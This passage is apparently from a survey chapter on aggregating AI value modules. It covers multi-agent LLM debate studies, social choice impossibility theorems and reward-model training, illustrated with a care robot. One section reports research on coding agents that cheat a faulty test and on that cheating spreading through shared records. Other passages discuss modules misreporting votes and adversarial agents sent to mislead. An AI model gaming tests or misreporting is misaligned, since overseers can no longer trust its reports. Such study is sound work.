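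Noothigattu and colleagues defend their arbiter by arguing that observers can see which policy is in control at every step. That helps observers find faults, but it doesn't explain why the arbiter picked that policy.

A distinction in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) makes the objection less damaging. Philosophers separate *overall* judgements, such as that an action is right, from *contributory* ones, such as that a promise is a reason to keep an appointment. Anyone who acts has to reach an overall judgement, so it is not in itself a defect that an arbiter does. Knoks and Slavkovik criticise a single reward because it allows an action to be good in only one respect, while separate modules preserve the other respects. In their example, someone breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner to save a drowning child. Saving the child is right, but the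 promise still explains why the person should apologise. A care robot that tells the family could likewise use Autonomy's score of 0 as a reason to explain itself to the patient, if its arbiter keeps the scores of the modules it overrules.

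## Language-model agents that discuss until they agree

Most of the aggregators described so far take the modules' judgements as fixed, so the Health module's judgement of each option does not change during the process. Modules built from language models can read one another's reasons and revise their judgements before the system decides.

### The case for discussion

Suppose Health scores silence (R) at 0 because it assumes the patient has no good reason to refuse the medicine. Autonomy can read an earlier conversation in which the patient complained that the pills caused dizziness. Once Autonomy mentions this, Health may lower its score for persuasion (P), and Honesty may suggest asking the doctor for a different medicine. A weighted sum, vote or bargaining formula can only compare options that someone has already listed. The discussion would also leave a written record of why the robot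 called the doctor.

*Enhancing Value Alignment of LLMs with Multi-agent system and Combinatorial Fusion* (2026) warns that merging finished answers can produce diluted or incoherent replies. Agents that talk before answering have a chance to resolve their conflicts. In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, Yaacov (2025) proposes a deliberating system that looks for outcomes that combine the competing values or compensate for the value that loses.

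The correction of facts is the easiest of these benefits to measure. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions separately. On the questions where the copies disagreed, each one reconsidered its answer under three conditions: alone, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. With the reasoning in view, copies that had started wrong adopted a correct answer from a peer about 40% of the time if one was available. Copies that had started right adopted a wrong answer about 32% of the time. (Both figures adjust for how many peers shared the original answer.)

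Discussion therefore corrected more answers than it made wrong, but many of the changes had nothing to do with the peers. When copies reconsidered alone, they changed 37% of the answers. A majority vote was right on 77.35% of all the questions whether it followed solitary reconsideration or the full exchange of reasoning, but the exchange used 57% more tokens.

Discussion has even less to correct when the disagreement is about values. If the modules agree on the facts but still favour different options, they can reach agreement only if some of them concede, and it matters a great deal which ones do and why.

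### Rounds, turns and final decisions

Every discussion needs rules for who speaks when and how it ends. In *parallel* rounds, all the agents write at the same time, then read one another's answers before the next round. In *turn-taking*, each agent reads what the earlier speakers have written before it answers. The discussion may end when the agents reach a consensus, when they vote, or when a separate judge model, acting as an arbiter, reads the transcript and decides.

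*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies from 2023 to 2025, which describe 151 systems. About 47% of the systems use parallel rounds, 42% use turn-taking, and 8% mix the two. The agents decide jointly in 52% of the systems, and a judge decides in 39%. Among the 97 systems with a clearly defined rule for choosing an answer, 46% take a majority vote and 21% require consensus. Most systems use copies of a single model, and few of the turn-taking studies control for the order in which agents speak. Motger and colleagues conclude that designers have mostly followed convention. Each system involves about a dozen design decisions, so comparing two studies rarely shows which decision caused a difference in their results.

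Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, made a more controlled comparison. The agents were copies of Llama 3 with different expert personas, and only the way they reached a decision changed. With the small version of the model, consensus did best on tests of knowledge, averaging 36.0% on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, compared with 31.1% for voting. Voting and a judge did better at finding answers in a passage of text, scoring 56.7 and 57.2 against 43.6 for consensus. On these passage questions, consensus had the advantage only when the passage did not contain an answer. Such questions often include a tempting wrong answer, and several agents in a row had to accept it before the group got the question wrong.

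The pattern was much weaker with the larger version of Llama 3. The gap on MMLU-Pro shrank to 2.6 points (57.2% against 54.6%), and voting was slightly ahead on an easier knowledge test. In advanced mathematics, which Kaesberg classes as a logic task, consensus scored 23.2% and voting 12.0%. These results don't support a general rule about which way of deciding is best.

On questions that require several steps of reasoning, average accuracy varied with how the agents communicated. It was 58.3% when the first agent wrote an answer and the others responded to it, 62.8% when every agent wrote its own first draft, and 65.7% when the agents worked in parallel and saw only the answers from the previous round. Extra rounds before the vote tended to lower accuracy, apparently because long discussions drifted from the question.

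The agents also agreed very readily. On a broad knowledge test, 80% of discussions that needed only a majority ended in the first round. Approval voting, which lets an agent endorse any number of answers, mostly failed because the agents endorsed so many that the answers tied. Of the discussions that used it, 59% ran to the five-round limit. An answer key shows when easy agreement has led to a mistake. The care robot has no answer key for its dilemma, so a hasty consensus would look the same as a considered one.

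### Groups that accept more harm

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* tested how discussion changes the moral judgements of six models, GPT-4.1 and five open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each model rated how acceptable various actions were on a scale from 1 to 7, first alone and then in groups of two or three. The groups talked for six rounds and were told to work towards a shared judgement. In *personal* dilemmas, the action harms someone directly, such as pushing one person to their death to save five. In *impersonal* dilemmas, the harm is less direct, such as flipping a switch with the same result.

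On personal dilemmas, the groups were more willing than lone models to accept harm to one person for the benefit of many. The estimated effect was 0.59 on a logarithmic scale, so the odds of a rating above any given level were about 1.8 times as high in a group. If a lone model had a 50% chance of rating an action at 5 or more, the same model in a group would have a 64% chance. Ratings on impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly. The shift on personal dilemmas appeared in all six models and was largest in Gemma 3, though for GPT-4.1 it was significant only in groups of three.

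Each group consisted of copies of one model, and none of the copies had a value to defend. No group contained a utilitarian module that could win the argument, and averaging the copies' separate ratings would have produced no systematic shift. The change came from the discussion, but it would be useful to know how much of it depends on hearing another agent's arguments and how much on thinking about the dilemma again. Hao and colleagues found that many answers change on solitary reconsideration, so a good test would have a lone model reconsider each dilemma six times.

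Groups of people shift in the same direction, and one study attributes this to greater sensitivity to consequences. The models followed no single pattern. All six models except Qwen3 became more willing to harm some people to help others. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a moral rule when doing so had the best consequences. Groups of Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to some decisions with the worst overall outcomes. Features of language that predict the shift in people, such as emotional wording and a focus on harm, didn't predict it in the models. A designer therefore can't rely on research about human committees to predict what a committee of models will do.

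These experiments show that discussion can influence decisions in ways that don't appear in the table of scores and credences. A designer could give Autonomy a credence of 0.45, let the modules talk, and get decisions that reflect a bias nobody chose. We can't tell from these experiments whether discussion would push the care robot towards telling the family, because the robot isn't choosing between one life and five.

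### Inertia and conformity

The order in which agents speak can also change the result. For *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) collected 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing those that had divided commenters most. They ran more than 30,000 debates, mainly among GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models had four rounds to agree on one of five verdicts, such as that the writer was at fault or that nobody was. They instructed the models to change their verdict if necessary, but not just to reach agreement.

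In parallel debates between two models, GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdicts. It revised 3.1% of them against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini, while the other two models revised between 28% and 41% of theirs. This pattern reversed when the models took turns. Nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement in the first round when Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, compared with only about 40% when GPT-4.1 spoke first.

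Sachdeva and van Nuenen explain this with two tendencies. *Inertia* is a model's tendency to repeat its own previous verdict, and *conformity* is its tendency to adopt verdicts that other models have already given. They estimated both by assigning each possible verdict *v* a score:

$$\text{score}(v) = b_v + \alpha\,s_v + \gamma_{\text{prev}}\,n_v^{\text{prev}} + \gamma_{\text{within}}\,n_v^{\text{within}}$$

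A verdict with a higher score is more likely. Here *b<sub>v</sub>* covers the model's general preference for the verdict and the details of the dilemma, and *s<sub>v</sub>* is 1 if the model gave that verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise. The two counts, *n*, are the number of times the verdict has come up in previous rounds and earlier in the current round. The coefficient *α* measures inertia, and the two *γ* coefficients measure conformity. The table shows how much each factor multiplies the odds of a verdict:

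| Model | Own previous verdict | Each earlier speaker in this round | Each time in previous rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

If GPT-4.1 would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing a verdict, that chance rises to 89% if it chose the same verdict in the previous round, and to 90% if another model has just chosen it. In parallel rounds, GPT-4.1 chooses its first verdict before reading the other models' verdicts, and then tends to keep it. When the models take turns and GPT-4.1 goes second, it reads the first model's verdict before choosing, so it often adopts that verdict and then keeps it.

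These habits also affect which values prevail, because the models tended to appeal to different ones. GPT-4.1 stressed personal autonomy and honest communication more than its opponents did, while Claude and Gemini put more weight on empathy and constructive dialogue. When Claude and Gemini changed their verdicts in parallel debates, they often adopted GPT-4.1's values too. When all three models debated, with GPT-4.1 speaking first and Claude last, more than 70% of dilemmas ended with the verdict that the writer was not at fault. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. If a robot's value modules debate in turn, an engineer who reorders them to save time could also change the robot's moral decisions.

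Instructions only partly controlled this behaviour. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to value agreement as much as correctness, all three changed their verdicts more often but didn't reach agreement more often. GPT-4.1 remained the least flexible.

#### Newer models and assigned values

Newer models have since replaced all three, as Sachdeva and van Nuenen acknowledge. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested more recent ones, including three versions of GPT-5.6. Groups of two or three models debated 50 questions of political and social opinion, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile in each reply. The models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of friendly replies, but in only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Even so, a model's final choice was the same as its first in 92% to 97% of comparisons.

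This looks like strong inertia, but it doesn't establish that newer models change their answers less readily than older ones. Every model in Qian's experiment had committed to an answer before the debate began, and GPT-4.1 had also kept its answer under that condition. The questions were different too, and a model's answers may be harder to change on politics than on a stranger's family quarrel.

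The agents in these experiments had no assigned values to represent. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) comes closer to a committee of values, because its agents argued about moral dilemmas while playing people with different characteristics. Political ideology and personality best predicted how an agent judged a case and how it fared in the debate. An assigned role can therefore shape the outcome of a discussion, which is what a designer of value modules would want.

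Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, gave two copies of the model Qwen3-14B opposing priorities, such as cutting costs and maximising quality, or following procedure and improvising. The copies negotiated over a dilemma for up to seven turns, or until a judge model found that they had agreed on a concrete plan. The judge scored the plan for how well it expanded people's ability to understand, act and flourish. If the copies failed to agree, the score was zero. Training on these scores made the model substantially better at resolving conflicts than a version trained for the same goal without negotiation.

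However, the test cases closely resembled the training cases, and language models judged the results. The reward also trains agents to prefer any tolerable agreement to none. That is sensible for two departments that share a budget, but in the care robot it would train Autonomy to give way even when the patient's wishes should decide the matter. No published test seems to give current models different moral values, assign each value a credence and check whether the group's decisions reflect those credences.

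### Pressure from the group

Such a test matters because a conversation, unlike a weighted sum or a moral parliament, has no obvious way to weight modules by credence. A module's influence depends instead on how persuasive the other agents find it.

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, measured some of what makes agents persuasive. One agent made the final decision after reading the opinions of five peers. Some peers had secret instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two adversaries, but their accuracy fell sharply when there were three, which gave the wrong answer a majority. With five adversaries, the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B fell below 10%. More capable adversaries lowered accuracy more, and so did longer arguments, even when there was only one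 adversary.

The models in this study are now old, and its questions all had correct answers. If the effects carry over to moral questions, they would undermine proportional say. A module that wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence would gain influence even though its credence had not changed. Running two copies of Autonomy would also strengthen it, even if the copies split its credence between them. A designer could limit the length of messages and allow each value one speaker, but this would give the values a roughly equal say, whatever their credences.

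Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports this effect in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Its instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told it to report any task it could not complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, and the share that cheated was 4% when the record contained only honest work and 94% when it contained a cheat marked as accepted.

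Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat. Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may treat the label "accepted" as permission, which would explain why they copied the same code more often when it carried that label. The record also shows them a working method, so they could learn from even a rejected cheat. Permission is the more worrying explanation for a committee of values, because a care robot can work out how to mislead a patient without a teammate's example.

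Objections from honest agents worked well if they came early. When the cheat had no label, a warning in the team chat cut the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. In a separate experiment, a second warning removed nearly all the cheating that remained after the first. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. If the care robot's modules kept a shared log of past decisions, the Honesty module would need to be able to object before a deceptive decision entered the log as a success.

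Cheating doesn't always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the agents in the study were instances of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all the tasks were programming problems. In networks of 256 of these agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but every agent followed the rules on the next problem. Nobody knows yet whether lying or breaking a confidence would spread in the same way.

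### Should the user see the disagreement?

Even a well-run discussion may hide a disagreement that the user ought to know about. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that when reasonable people disagree about values, an AI system should keep the disagreement visible. They ask for three behaviours. *Scoping* means presenting a view as one of several, *signalling* means pointing out a conflict between values instead of hiding it, and *repair* means changing position because of reasons, not pressure.

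Their argument is about assistants that talk to one person, and their evidence is a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. On contested questions, both models tended to move towards the user's view without giving a principled reason. The worry applies at least as strongly to a committee of modules. A patient who is told only that the robot's modules agreed on persuasion can't tell whether the Autonomy module's position changed because of a good argument or because it was outnumbered.

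Publishing the transcript would not fully solve this. When agents in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates moved from disagreement to consensus, the overlap in the values they cited rose by 30% to 60%. The last round may therefore show little of the original conflict. Conversely, Qian's friendly agents reported strong agreement while keeping their own positions.

The main objection to showing disagreement is that the robot has to act. If it lays out the case for each option and waits for an answer, it stays silent in the meantime, which is what Autonomy recommended. It also can't ask the family to decide, because asking would reveal the refusal. A long list of considerations would also burden someone who is ill. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes a system in which agents with different assigned values discuss ethical questions with people as a form of training. The group doesn't have to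 act on its conclusions, so open disagreement does no harm. Even so, pilot participants found long messages tiring, and the developers limited each one to 150 characters.

Yaacov proposes that several decisions can be justified in the same case, as long as each meets a universal moral threshold. The modules would then only have to agree on which options are unacceptable, and the patient's known preferences could settle the choice among the rest. In the care robot case, though, objections from Health and Autonomy may again rule out every option except persuasion, which would leave the patient nothing to choose.

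The need for a single decision justifies ending the discussion, but not hiding that there was a conflict. The robot can try to persuade the patient and still tell them that there was also a strong case for leaving the matter alone. The most trustworthy record of the conflict is each module's conclusion before it received the others'. Kaesberg's results favour independent first drafts for accuracy anyway, so the robot would only have to save them. Comparing these drafts with the final decision would show which modules had changed their conclusions, and a reviewer could then check whether the discussion had supplied a good reason.

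## Can conflicting judgements be combined consistently?

If the modules still disagree after a discussion, the system needs a rule that turns their judgements into one decision. Majority voting is attractive because it doesn't need a common scale. The robot compares two options at a time and picks the one most modules prefer. This works in the care robot example, where persuasion (P) beats both telling the family (T) and silence (R) by two modules to one, so the robot tries persuasion.

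Majority voting works here because the options lie on a line from most to least intrusive (T, P, R), and each module ranks an option lower the further it is from its first choice. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have preferences of this shape, majority voting always gives a consistent ranking, with the first choice of the middle voter (here, Honesty) at the top.

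### A majority that goes in circles

Two changes to the case break this pattern. Suppose the robot has promised the patient that it will keep the refusal private, so Honesty now ranks T last. Suppose also that the patient has told the robot to stop asking, so Autonomy now ranks calling the family above trying again to persuade the patient.

| Module | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | T | P | R |
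| Autonomy | R | T | P |
| Honesty | P | R | T |

Health and Autonomy rank T above P, Health and Honesty rank P above R, and Autonomy and Honesty rank R above T. Each option loses to another, so majority voting picks no winner. Weighting the modules by credence doesn't help, because the three majorities then have weights of 0.80, 0.55 and 0.65, all more than half. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and theorists call it a *Condorcet cycle*.

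An agent that follows the cycle can waste resources indefinitely. Suppose each change of plan takes the robot a minute, and every module gives a minute's delay less weight than the choice of plan. The robot starts with P. Health and Autonomy rank T above P, so it prepares to call the family. Autonomy and Honesty rank R above T, so it cancels the call. Health and Honesty rank P above R, so it prepares to persuade the patient again. A majority supported every change, but after three minutes the robot is back at P. All three modules rank P without the delay above P with it, so the robot has violated the Pareto condition. Philosophers call this a *money pump*, because someone who charged a small fee for each change of plan could keep collecting it.

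The robot can avoid the loop by discarding any option that loses a comparison, but then the order of the comparisons determines the outcome, because the option that enters last always wins. If the robot compares T with P first, T wins and then loses to R. If it starts with P and R, the final winner is T, and if it starts with R and T, the final winner is P.

If three modules ranked three options at random, a cycle would occur in one case out of 18. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, even with only three voters, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of options grows. Their proof uses a model of random rankings in which some options can be more popular than others. With three voters, the chance that one option beats all the others shrinks roughly in inverse proportion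 to the square root of the number of options. A robot that composes its own sentences has thousands of options. However, value modules don't rank options at random, and cycles should be rarer when the options differ mainly in one respect, such as intrusiveness.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) cites evidence that deliberation among people sometimes brings their preferences closer to fitting along a single line. Discussion might therefore help even if it doesn't produce agreement.

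### Arrow's theorem and its version for modules

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn several voters' rankings into one overall ranking, and asked for four things:

- The rule always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, whatever the voters' rankings are.
- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the rule.
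- The rule's ranking of A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two options. (This is a form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives.)
- No voter is a dictator, whose preferences the rule follows whenever that voter prefers one option to another.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three options. The problem remains even though a robot only needs to choose one action, not rank them all. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a similar theorem holds for rules that pick a single winner.

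Although modules usually provide scores instead of rankings, Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006) applied Arrow's reasoning to them in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*. As Simpkins and Isbell summarise the result, no rule for three or more actions can simultaneously work with any set of modules, satisfy unanimity and independence, produce results that don't depend on each module's scale, and avoid a dictator. These are natural requirements for software such as Arbi-Q, which was meant to combine modules written by different programmers.

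The proof has three steps.

1. **Scores reduce to rankings.** Health gives T a 10 and P a 6. If the unit and the zero point are both arbitrary, Health could just as well give them 1 and 0, or any other two numbers in the same order. A rule that ignores such changes, and considers only these two options when it compares them, can't use the size of the gap. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that scores don't avoid Arrow's result unless one voter's scores are comparable with another's.
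2. **Power over one pair spreads to every pair.** Suppose the rule ranks T above P whenever a certain group of modules does, even if all the others disagree. Let the group rank T first, P second and R third, while all the other modules rank P first. The rule must rank T above P because the group does, and P above R because every module does, so it must rank T above R. Nothing in this argument depends on how the other modules rank T against R, so the group also gets its way on that pair. Similar arguments cover the remaining pairs.
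3. **The powerful group shrinks to one module.** By unanimity, all the modules together form such a group. Suppose Health and Honesty are enough, and take the rankings from the cycle above. Both prefer P to R, so the rule does too. If the rule also ranks T above R, it sides with Health against the other two modules. If it doesn't, it must rank P above T, which sides with Honesty against the other two. One module has therefore prevailed alone, and by step 2 it prevails on every pair. The same argument shrinks larger groups.

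The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that the theorem doesn't apply to moral values. A person might rank the same options in many different ways, but a moral criterion's ranking of them is fixed, so a rule for combining values needn't handle every possible set of rankings. This is a good objection when a designer knows how a fixed set of modules ranks the options. It is weaker against Bhat and colleagues, whose rule has to work with modules that nobody has written yet.

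### What each rule gives up

Every method of combining modules has to violate at least one of the conditions. The main ones compare as follows:

| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Scale invariance |
| First-choice vote | Independence |
| Variance voting | Independence |
| Nash's bargaining formula | Invariance to the zero point, or independence |
| Strict priority order | Non-dictatorship |
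| Arbiter | Non-dictatorship, if the arbiter counts as a module |

The weighted sum meets the other conditions, and by Harsanyi's theorem it is the only kind of rule that also treats gambles consistently. Variance voting violates independence, as the doomsday action showed. Ecoffet and Lehman accept this violation because theorists generally consider the Pareto condition more important than independence.

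Nash's formula shows that the theorem depends on the zero point as well as the unit. The formula raises each module's score to the power of its credence and multiplies the results. If every module has a meaningful zero and no score falls below it, this method satisfies unanimity and independence, has no dictator, and gives the same result whatever units the modules use. But the decision can change if a designer moves the zero, or if an irrelevant option sets it.

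In a strict priority order, the top module is a dictator in Arrow's sense. An arbiter such as Arbi-Q is less obviously one, because it follows different modules in different situations. Simpkins and Isbell argue that it meets all of Arrow's other conditions, but it does not fully meet independence. Suppose the arbiter follows Honesty to get P. A designer then adds the option of reading out every known side effect, which Honesty ranks first but the arbiter's own objective rates poorly. No module now ranks P first, so the arbiter can't choose it and may choose T instead. Independence is violated because adding an option that isn't chosen has changed the result from P to T.

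Another possible escape is to let the rule produce intransitive ties, so that A ties with B, and B with C, while A beats C. Allan Gibbard showed that the only rules this makes possible give each member of some group a veto. If all three modules belong to that group in the original care robot case, every pair of options ties, because the modules disagree about every pair.

Giving each module the final say in its own field doesn't work either. With the rankings from the earlier cycle, Health and Honesty alone produce another one. Health decides between T and P, because how best to get the patient to take the medicine is a medical question, and it ranks T above P. Honesty decides between R and T, because telling the family would break a promise, and it ranks R above T. Both modules rank P above R, so T beats P, P beats R, and R beats T. This is an instance of another of Sen's theorems, which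 doesn't assume independence. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra 2023) applies both Sen's and Arrow's theorems to language models that learn from human feedback.

Using grades is a more promising way around Arrow's theorem. Suppose the modules rate each option as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and the robot ranks the options by their middle grade. With an odd number of modules, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. The modules must share the same threshold for each grade, but the step from poor to acceptable doesn't have to equal the step from acceptable to good. If their thresholds differ, an impossibility result much like Arrow's applies. The method also ignores how bad an option's lowest grade is. With the care robot's original scores as grades, T and P tie at 6, even though Autonomy gives T a 0.

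### Teaching a single model to copy the votes

Training one reward model on the modules' pairwise votes does not avoid the choice when those votes form a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) analyses a cycle like the care robot's, in which each option gets two thirds of the votes against the next. In the standard training method, matching a two-thirds vote requires a reward difference of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). The three differences around the cycle should therefore add up to about 2.08, but they must add up to zero because the cycle ends at the option where it started. The reward that fits the votes best gives all three options the same score.

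A cruder model may avoid the cycle by treating some of the options as the same, but then it can't represent the modules' preferences between them. Dong and colleagues prove that a richer model loses fewer distinctions but may have more cycles. In their experiments, a model of intermediate complexity often had the lowest total error.

Training can also break the Pareto condition. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat each principle, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, as a voter that compares answers. They show that a trained reward model may score one answer above another even when every principle ranks it lower. Disagreements between the principles limit how much weight the model can give to any kind of difference between answers, and the model fits large or frequent differences first. It can then reverse the ranking on a small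 difference, even when all the principles agree about it. In an example with two principles, the learned reward is close to a weighted sum in which one principle has a negative weight.

More flexible models can still violate the Pareto condition, including polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and some small neural networks. Hollender and Kraiczy could guarantee the condition for simple linear rewards, but only with idealised data in which the comparisons cover every kind of difference evenly. A designer who already has the modules' scores can avoid the problem by adding them with fixed positive weights. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the standard training method also violates independence, because the learned ranking of two answers depends on which other comparisons are in the data.

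### When the reasons and the verdict don't match

Committees can also be inconsistent when their members answer yes-or-no questions. Suppose the care robot may give an injection only if the benefit is real and the patient has consented. Three evaluators consider the case:

| Evaluator | Is the benefit real? | Did the patient consent? | Is the injection permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
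| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each evaluator is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is the *discursive dilemma*, which legal scholars first studied in courts with several judges.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that other rules have the same problem. If a rule works for any consistent set of individual judgements and treats all evaluators and all propositions alike, it cannot always give a complete and consistent set of answers when the questions include two independent propositions and their conjunction. The table shows why. "The benefit is real", "the patient consented" and "the injection is not permissible" have two supporters each, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory. Rejecting them means concluding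 that there is no benefit and no consent but that the injection is permissible, which is also contradictory.

Under a *premise-based* rule, the evaluators vote on each condition and the conclusion is derived from the results, so the robot gives the injection. If they vote only on the conclusion, which is a *conclusion-based* rule, the robot doesn't give it. The premise-based rule provides reasons that people can check, but it can overrule a unanimous vote. Suppose the injection also requires that no gentler treatment would work, and each evaluator votes against a different one of the three conditions. All three evaluators then reject the injection, but the robot gives it because each condition passes two to one.

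The choice also depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose each evaluator has an independent 70% chance of being right about each of the two original conditions. If both conditions hold, the premise-based rule permits the injection 61% of the time and the conclusion-based rule 49%. If the patient hasn't consented but the benefit is real, the premise-based rule permits it 17% of the time and the conclusion-based rule 11%. A designer who mainly fears treating people without consent has some reason to prefer the conclusion-based rule.

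A committee of specialists can also assign each question to one module. The Health module decides whether the benefit is real, the Autonomy module decides whether the patient consented, and the conclusion follows from their answers. This is consistent because the two questions are logically independent, but it no longer treats the modules equally, and the robot depends on a single module for each answer.

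### Can a module gain by misreporting?

So far, the modules have reported their judgements truthfully, but they might not. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win, either the rule has a dictator or some voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting its ranking. In the original care robot case, for example, R wins the credence-weighted first-choice vote with 0.45. If Health votes for P instead of its true favourite, T, then P wins with 0.55 and Health gets 6 points instead of 0.

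Random choice only partly solves the problem. Ecoffet and Lehman note that letting a randomly picked module decide is the only lottery that meets a related set of conditions from Gibbard, but it rules out compromises.

The theorem matters less when a designer can read the modules' scores directly. A module trained only to make its Q-values more accurate has no ballot to falsify. The theorem matters for modules that learn how to vote, as in Nash voting. It may also matter for language-model modules that report their own scores, especially if they were rewarded in training when the system chose the option they scored highest.

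Even when the aggregator reads the scores directly, the people who write the modules can still manipulate the result. Suppose a drug company supplies the Health module and wants the robot to call the family. Under variance voting, it can't gain from using a larger unit, but it can lower Health's score for P from 6 to 1. If the spreads are calculated from this case alone, T then wins with a total of 0.010, ahead of P at −0.004 and R at −0.006. Preventing this requires checking how the writers chose the scores, for example by comparing them with patients' actual health outcomes.

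### Incommensurable or just hard to compare?

Modules with a common scale would avoid Arrow's theorem, because a weighted sum of their scores would no longer depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Philosophers have long disputed whether such a scale exists for values like health and autonomy.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, defends Isaiah Berlin's position that many values are *incommensurable*, meaning they have no common measure. On this account, designers can't find the correct weights because "there is no right weighting to know". Spizzirri adds that keeping the values separate only postpones the difficulty. When the system acts, it has to use an implicit weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking a person about every decision is impractical.

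The best-known argument for incommensurability uses small improvements. Suppose a thoughtful nurse can't say whether P or R is better for the patient. If they were equal, a slightly better version of P, perhaps with kinder wording, would beat R. But the nurse may still be unable to choose between the improved P and R. It seems to follow that neither of the original options is better and that they aren't equal.

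The argument isn't conclusive, because ignorance would produce the same behaviour. Someone who can't tell which of two suitcases is heavier will still be unsure after adding a coin to one, yet both suitcases have a definite weight. People also make some trade-offs with confidence. Few would let a patient die to avoid a moment's intrusion, or take away all of a patient's freedom to prevent a mild headache. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that people seem able to handle such trade-offs, and suggest that a common scale may be difficult rather than impossible to find.

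These easy cases don't prove that an exact scale exists, but they suggest that the possible exchange rates have limits, which may be enough for a robot to choose well. In the care robot, the weighted sum picks P whenever the correct multiplier for Health's scores is between about 0.4 and 1.9. A designer who is confident that the multiplier falls in that range can ignore the rest of the dispute in this case.

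If the range is too wide to settle a decision, an arbitrary choice may be reasonable, but a series of such choices can be harmful. Suppose the robot can't rank R against either the ordinary or the kinder version of P. It might switch from the kinder version to R, and later from R to the ordinary version, which is worse than the kinder version it started with. The robot can prevent this by remembering the options it has already turned down and refusing anything worse than one of them.

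### What would settle the dispute over scales

Careful studies of how people trade values off could settle part of the dispute. If a common scale exists and people can apply it, their exchange rates between values should be consistent. Someone who treats one point of Health as worth two of Autonomy, and one of Autonomy as worth three of Honesty, should treat one of Health as worth six of Honesty. The rates should also predict that person's choices in new cases and stay the same when a researcher rewords a case.

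Another test is to give people more time and information. If the nurse's uncertainty about P and R shrinks as she learns more about the patient, the options were probably just hard to compare. If she remains uncertain after learning all the relevant facts and thinking the case through, it is more plausible that the options are incommensurable, although she might still be unsure about the moral question itself.

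Even perfectly consistent answers would only show that people use a scale, not that it is the right one. In discussing how to learn values from behaviour, Spizzirri makes the related point that what people choose doesn't establish what they ought to choose. People could also be consistent individually but disagree with one another, and the designer would then have to decide whose exchange rates to use.

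An engineer can narrow the care robot's options without resolving the philosophical question. If the studies put the multiplier for Health between 0.8 and 1.5, the robot should choose P throughout that range. If they put it between 1.5 and 2.5, that would rule out R, but the engineer would need another way to choose between P and T.

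## Do separate modules do better than a single agent?

A single agent that has learned to weigh health, autonomy and honesty together doesn't need a rule for weighing one module's output against another's. It chooses directly from the facts of a case. The large AI companies build their assistants this way, so anyone who proposes separate modules has to explain what they would add.

### The case for one agent

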